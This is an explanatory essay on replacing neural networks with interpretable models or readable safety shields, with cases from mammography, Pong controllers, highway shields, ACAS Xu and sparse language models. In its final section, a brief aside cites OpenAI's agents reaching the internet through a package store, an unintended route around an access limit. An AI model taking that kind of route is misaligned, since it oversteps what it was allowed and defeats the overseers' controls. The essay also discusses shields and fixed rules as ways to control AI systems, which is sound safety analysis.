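AsymMirai is also a poor explanation of Mirai, although Donnelly and colleagues call asymmetry a key to Mirai's reasoning. The two models' scores have a correlation of about 0.70, so they share only about half their variation. Rudin, a senior author of the study, had warned against treating an approximation of a model as an explanation of it. AsymMirai is more useful as a replacement for Mirai in a clinic willing to accept lower accuracy.

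### Whether prototypes explain the decision

Li and colleagues describe their network's explanations as loyal to what it computes, because the distances to the prototypes are a step in the calculation. No separate method has to reconstruct them afterwards. The claim is correct for that step. If an explanation gives a certain 4 as the prototype nearest to an image's code, that prototype is the nearest, and this is why the network classified the image as a 4.

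The encoder is an ordinary deep network, and it might place two images close together because their strokes are similarly thick or, in medical images, because both contain the same hospital's tag. A user sees only the images, not their codes, and will naturally assume that they are close because they look alike to a person, for instance because both have an open top. The distance between the codes does not confirm this. The penalties in training keep the prototypes near real images, but they do not control which properties of an image the encoder uses.

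Encoders can also be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which could move an image's code from near that of a 4 to near that of a 9. The network's explanation would then be that the image resembles a 9, which would accurately describe how the network classified it. AsymMirai's heat map also leaves the first stage unexplained, since it shows where the two breasts differ according to that stage but not how they differ.

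A reviewer can alter parts of randomly sampled images to test whether the network relied on the features its explanations identify. If it recognised a sparrow by its throat, altering the throat should increase the distance to the throat prototype, and altering the background should not.

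## Replacing networks that control machines or generate text

A network that steers a car affects its own later inputs, unlike one that diagnoses disease from X-rays. Each output changes what the sensors measure next, so one small mistake can lead to situations that the training data never contained. A language model likewise takes its own earlier words as input. A readable replacement for either kind of network has to perform well over long sequences of outputs, and a safety claim about the replacement has to cover those sequences too.

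### Copying a controller into a decision tree

A policy is the rule a controller uses to choose an action in each state. Many policies are networks trained by reinforcement learning. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) copied such networks into decision trees, where each branch is a series of tests, such as "is the ball left of the paddle?", that ends in an action. If every test compares one input with a threshold, each branch covers a box of states with sides parallel to the input axes. *VESPA* (2026), a later method for checking trees, notes that networks are harder to verify because their decision boundaries do not line up with the axes in this way.

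Bastani and colleagues call their algorithm VIPER. A tree trained only on recordings of the network would never learn what to do after its own mistakes, because the network doesn't make them. VIPER therefore lets the current tree control the system, records the states it reaches, looks up the network's action in each, and trains a new tree on all the data collected so far. For the video game Pong, it did this 80 times and kept the best tree.

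VIPER also concentrates on states in which a mistake is expensive. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated future reward if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the network takes over afterwards, and let $V(s)$ be the estimate if the network chooses the first action as well. VIPER draws training states with a probability proportional to

$$\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the ball in Pong is far away and every move leads to an estimated reward of 20. The weight is then zero, and it doesn't matter whether the tree copies the network there. If the ball is about to reach the paddle and the wrong move lowers the estimate to 5, the weight is 15. This weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score in Pong, while a similar method that counted all mistakes equally needed 7,967.

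| Task | Nodes in the tree | Reward, tree | Reward, network | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps |
| Simplified Pong, played against a wall | 31 | 250 | 250 | The player never loses |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far five states can change before the action does |
| Making a simulated two-legged robot run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

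The check of simplified Pong failed at first because, when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not make this mistake, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault, even though the tree had a perfect average score over its test games. Bastani and colleagues fixed the problem by adding one question at the top of the tree, and found that slightly lengthening the paddle also worked. With either change, the software proved in under five seconds that the player never loses. They could not say whether the network had other losing positions.

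The proof applies only to the tree, so a developer who wants its guarantee has to deploy the tree. The proof also depends on equations for how the ball moves. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they could check only local robustness there. Each check took under three seconds for the tree. For a network trained on the same inputs, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. For the pole, they replaced the true physics with a linear approximation. A car in traffic would need a model of other drivers, which is much harder to write down than the path of a ball.

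A tree can also inherit a fault from the network. In another version of the pole task, the controller was supposed to bring the system to rest. Both the network and the tree copied from it had perfect scores, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay up. To get a stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to copy a classical control algorithm instead.

### Trees that software can check but people cannot follow

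Someone can read the three-node tree for the pole in a few seconds, but the running robot's tree is too large for a person to work through in full to predict what the controller will do. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's large trees are explainable only in the sense that one can always list the conditions that led to an action.

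Recent successors use even larger trees. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) copies the policies of several cooperating agents into decision trees, using 100,000 recorded decisions and 50 input features. Each agent's tree has about 1,800 leaves with at most 15 questions per branch, and about 4,200 with up to 20. At one minute per leaf, a reviewer would need 30 hours to read the smaller tree for one agent, and would still have to work out how the agents affect one another.

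That method measures how often the tree and the network choose the same action on 20,000 held-out decisions. Harmless and fatal disagreements count equally in this figure, a problem VIPER's weighting was designed to avoid. A developer who quotes the figure in a safety case would also need to report what happens in the states where the tree and the network disagree.

Other researchers have worked on the proofs. *VESPA* describes a 2024 method that combines a solver designed for trees with a technique for finding every reachable state, however long the system runs, which removes the ten-step limit in the pole example. *VESPA*'s own method starts from a trained tree, searches for unsafe states several steps ahead, and adapts the policy, which Bastani and colleagues did by hand. In 2025 Andriushchenko and colleagues published a way to compute small trees directly from a model of the environment,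 without copying a network, but such methods often fail to scale to large environments.

Developers can also try to verify the network itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes tools that find a counterexample, prove that the system cannot reach an unsafe state, or list the unsafe regions. If such a tool succeeds on the network, replacing the network with a tree would add no support for the claim that the tool verified.

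### A readable limit on an unreadable controller

A developer can also keep the network and add a shield, a separate component that blocks unsafe actions before the machine carries them out. This is much like the rule outside the braking monitor, which applies the brakes above a certain closing speed. The network can then be as complicated as the developer likes, because the safety claim depends on the shield.

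A shield is usually a large table of permitted actions, computed from a model of the environment, and may be as hard to understand as the network. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into small decision trees. They first calculate the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$, looking $h$ steps ahead:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

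Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $\text{risk}(s',h-1)$ is the lowest probability of an accident that any policy could achieve from $s'$ in the remaining steps. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold $\epsilon$. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky one.

Suppose a car is 4 metres from an obstacle and its operator wants to know why the shield prevents the car from keeping its speed. Because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, the first tree classifies the state as critical, meaning that some actions are too risky. A second tree, made for the states in that branch, shows that only braking is permitted below 5 metres. If the operator wants more detail, the software displays the likely consequences. At its current speed, the car would be 2 metres from the obstacle after one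 step, and even braking would then be too late.

The table gives the sizes of the shields and trees. The highway shields enforce a distance of 20 metres from other vehicles.

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in one tree for the whole shield | Nodes in the tree that classifies states | Nodes in a tree of permitted actions, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
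| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Aircraft taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Someone asking why the shield blocked a single action has to read very little. A reviewer who must approve the shield before deployment has to read all of it, and may prefer the single tree of 555 nodes to a collection of small trees, one for each risky branch. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the trees. The trees' small size also depends partly on which quantities they can test, and in several tasks the researchers supplied useful ones, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle.

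The strength of the shield's guarantee depends on the threshold. The highway shields permit no risk. In a game where an agent crosses slippery ice, the threshold was 7.5% per action, so the shield blocked a move with a risk of at least 8%. But each action's risk is calculated as if the agent will play as safely as possible afterwards, so an agent that keeps taking permitted risks can have a total risk well above 7.5%.

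Even the shields that permit no risk depend on a correct model of the environment. If the vehicle ahead can brake harder than the model assumes, the shield may permit a following distance that leads to a crash, and the explanation from its trees will be just as clear as for a correct decision. The shield also needs correct measurements. In a car, the distance to an obstacle may come from another network that processes camera images, and the shield does not protect against an obstacle that this network fails to detect. *VESPA* adds that a shield must stay in place for as long as the system operates, whereas a repaired policy does not need one.

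### ACAS Xu: a network proposed as the replacement

Aviation engineers have considered the opposite exchange, replacing lookup tables with neural networks. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones that advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". It takes its decisions from five large tables, one for each possible previous advisory, computed in advance from a probabilistic model of encounters. Together the tables take up about 4.7 GB, too much for typical onboard computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate them. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) reports that all the networks together take up less than 3 MB, compared with 2 GB for a version of the tables.

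In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of these networks with the tables. They also built an exact alternative, a binary decision diagram, which is a decision tree that tests one input bit at a time and merges identical branches. The sizes below are for one of the five tables.

| Representation | Memory | Agreement with the original advisories |
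|---|---|---|
| Original table, with a score for every advisory | 944 MB | Exact |
| Table with only the chosen advisory | About 94 MB | Exact |
| Neural networks | 0.5 MB | 92–99% of states that are clear of conflict; 57–70% of states that need a turn |
| Neural networks and a table of their errors | At least 65 MB | Exact |
| Binary decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | Exact |

The networks were least accurate in the states that matter most. An average over all states would have hidden this, because most states are clear of conflict. Part of the mismatch may have a harmless cause, which is that the networks may have learned a different version of the tables. The tables have ten values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, while the networks cover nine. But *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found the networks unsafe by another method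 as well, following encounters in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next input.

All five decision diagrams together need only about 12 MB, which makes the case for using networks to save memory much weaker. The diagrams are also easy to verify. To prove that the system never gives a forbidden advisory under stated conditions, software intersects the set of states that meet the conditions with the set that receive the advisory. If the sets share no states, the claim holds for every state in the table, and otherwise each shared state is a counterexample. Boniol and colleagues used this method to prove that ACAS Xu never orders a turn when a slower intruder approaches from directly behind, within a stated range of distances.

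Boniol and colleagues also checked ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed and verified on some of the networks. Four fail for at least one of the original tables, and Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the properties are wrong. The networks and tables therefore differ enough that a safety proof about one does not carry over to the other. Even a perfect copy of a table guarantees only agreement with the table, so engineers still have to establish that the table gives good advice.

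These diagrams are too long for anyone to read, at about 1.5 million lines when translated into the programming language C. They also leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to choose an advisory when several aircraft are nearby, so they work only for encounters with one intruder.

#### Keeping a table of the network's errors

A Safety Net combines a network with a table of its errors, so it replaces only part of the network's output. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built two for simplified open-source versions of the system, one for horizontal and one for vertical advice. They ran the networks on every point of a grid of inputs and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. The networks were right at 99.65% of the horizontal points and 97.77% of the vertical ones. EASA asks developers to show how well a model generalises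 from its training data, and here a comparison at every grid point replaces a statistical estimate.

The guarantee covers the grid points. Between them, the system uses the advisory for the nearest point, whereas the original implementation interpolates the scores. The error table for vertical advice has roughly 800,000 entries and takes up 221 of the Safety Net's 223 MiB.

Christensen and colleagues compare their systems, at 4.8 and 223 MiB, with the 4 GiB table that the full system needs. But these are simplified versions with far fewer states, about 2.2 million for horizontal advice and 36.5 million for vertical. A plain list with one byte for each state's advisory would take about 2 and 35 MiB and give exactly the same advice without a network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better storage could shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, and networks might save more space in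 the full system because it has many more states. At the published sizes, however, the networks make these systems larger and harder to check than plain lists would be.

### Language models with fewer connections

Language models have no table of correct answers like the one for ACAS Xu, so researchers who want models they can interpret have to change how they train them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains, and each neuron has only a few connections.

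Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance above a set level. The remaining circuit was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuit in an ordinary model of similar overall ability. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the text. Deleting this circuit from the full model made it much worse at the task.

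Another circuit allowed the researchers to predict a failure. The model decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. In a long list, this average should become too small, causing the model to close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A safety reviewer needs explanations that correctly predict behavior on new inputs, as this one did.

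Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. At that rate, if a useful model had 10,000 such circuits, one person would need about 40 working years to interpret them all. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes a step towards automating this work. It gives evidence that many of the weights left in a sparse model can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

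A bigger obstacle is that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way, and hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. They also suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing one to study a narrow behaviour such as deception, but this would produce an explanation of the existing model rather than a replacement for it.

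### Language models built around named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes a model's predictions pass through a layer of concepts that people can name. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this often lowers accuracy, because the model loses any useful information that the list of concepts does not cover. Designers can limit the drop in accuracy by adding a second channel for the missing information, but then the named concepts no longer account for the whole output.

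The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, which has eight billion weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that it has more than 100,000 concepts and describes earlier readable designs as substantially smaller. According to *Steerling-8B*, the announcement by its developer, Guide Labs, the model outperforms LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B on average across a set of benchmarks, with less training computation than either. Its results are also within range of models trained with two to ten times as much computation.

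These figures suggest that the penalty for readability need not be anywhere near the factor of 100 or more for sparse models. But they come from the developer, and LLaMA2-7B was small even when Meta released it in 2023. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released three years later, works as an agent on the company's internal programming tasks. A business that needs such an agent could not use Steerling-8B instead.

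It is also unclear how much of Steerling-8B people can read. Guide Labs reports that the concepts supply over 84% of the contribution to each word on average. The rest of the model supplies up to 16%, which could decide the choice of some words. A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the more basic objection that a label could look right without having caused the model's choice of word. As the post's author understands the design, the concept layer comes just before the output, and training rewards the model for matching labelled concepts. A reviewer can test this by switching a concept off and measuring whether the text changes as the label implies. Even if it does, the layers that activate the concepts are still an ordinary network, like the encoder in a prototype network for images.

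### What a replacement costs

The most visible drawback of replacing a network is lost accuracy. The tree for the running robot earned about 4% less reward than the network, and AsymMirai ranked cancer patients less accurately than the network it would replace. In other cases, such as the pole and both versions of Pong, there was no measured loss.

It is easy to underestimate how much expert labour is needed to choose inputs that people understand, read the model, and judge whether its behaviour is sensible. Concept models also need labels. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that many concept models for text rely on a prepared list of concepts or on one proposed by another language model. A machine-made list takes less work to produce, but people still have to check it. At one minute each, checking 100,000 concepts would take one person about 42 working weeks.

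Finding a good small model can take a lot of computation too, because the software has to choose among discrete structures, such as whole-number points or the questions in a tree. The networks in a Safety Net are tiny, but training the final versions took Christensen and colleagues 77 hours for horizontal advice and 269 hours for vertical advice.

The developer has to repeat some of this work whenever the data or the task changes. If VIPER copies an updated network, the new tree may contain a fault that the old one lacked, so the earlier proof no longer applies. Clinicians have to approve a points score again after it is retrained. Readable models therefore take relatively little work to maintain when the task is stable, but a lot when the developer updates the product every month.

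### A worked decision

Suppose a company has a network that detects hazards for a vehicle, and a readable model that could replace it. In tests, the network misses 1.0% of hazards and the readable model 1.4%. Over 100,000 hazards, the network would miss 1,000 and the replacement 1,400. The replacement therefore reduces total misses only if it prevents more than 400 other misses that testing would not have revealed.

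The two percentages already include the misses that the tests revealed, so counting them again would be a mistake. The additional misses must come from hazards that the tests left out or under-represented. For example, suppose the tests contained no hazards in low sunlight, and that in low sunlight the network misses every hazard while the readable model performs as it does elsewhere.

| Hazards in low sunlight, per 100,000 | Missed by the network | Missed by the replacement | Better choice |
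|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,198 | 1,400 | Network |
| 500 | 1,495 | 1,400 | Replacement |

The company does not know which row applies, because it has not tested in low sunlight. Reading the replacement may show that it does not depend on brightness, but this does not establish that the network depends on it. The company can find out by collecting examples of hazards in low sunlight and running both models on them. This test would reveal the fault if the network has it, and the engineers may then be able to repair the network and keep its lower error rate.

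A readable model can thus be worth building even if the company never deploys it, because reading it can expose faults in the data, as the asthma rule did with the pneumonia data. The 400 extra misses would occur only if the company used the readable model on the road. Deploying it would, however, let reviewers know that the model they read is the one in use. If the company deploys the network instead, reviewers can repair the faults they think of, but others may remain.

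The calculation also assumes that the two error rates are accurate and that all misses are equally serious. In a test with 1,000 hazards, the models would have missed 10 and 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the replacement's extra misses are mostly plastic bags and the network's hidden ones are pedestrians, the company should weight the misses by expected harm. The comparison should also include false alarms and the cost of the replacement.

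### When replacement is feasible

The examples suggest the following conditions. Each row assumes that the resulting system performs well enough for its purpose.

| Option | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole network | The inputs are few and meaningful, and people or software can check the entire replacement | The tree that balances a pole |
| Keep the network behind a readable shield | The danger depends on a few quantities that sensors measure reliably, engineers have a good model of the surroundings, and a safe action is almost always available | The highway shields |
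| Keep the network and correct its known errors | There is a finite list of inputs with a correct answer for each, and a simpler exact representation would be too large | Possibly the full ACAS Xu system |
| Neither replace nor shield the network | Nobody can express the harm as a condition on measured quantities, and readable models are far less capable | A frontier language model that gives open-ended advice |

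A language model may belong in different rows for different uses. Nobody can write a rule that recognises all harmful advice, but a fixed rule can prevent an agent from deleting files or contacting computers outside an approved list. The rule has to cover every route to those actions, including unintended ones like the package store through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet.

A system can meet the conditions for full replacement and still be unsafe. The rule "brake when the closing speed exceeds 0.25" is easy to read, but it ignores distance, and engineers would need measurements of stopping distances to know whether 0.25 is the right limit for a wet road. Reading also becomes less reliable as a model grows. A reviewer can find each of 1,800 branches plausible and still overlook that two neighbouring branches make the controller switch back and forth, as the paddle did in simplified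 Pong. The Pong tree had only 31 nodes, and it was the verification software that found the fault.
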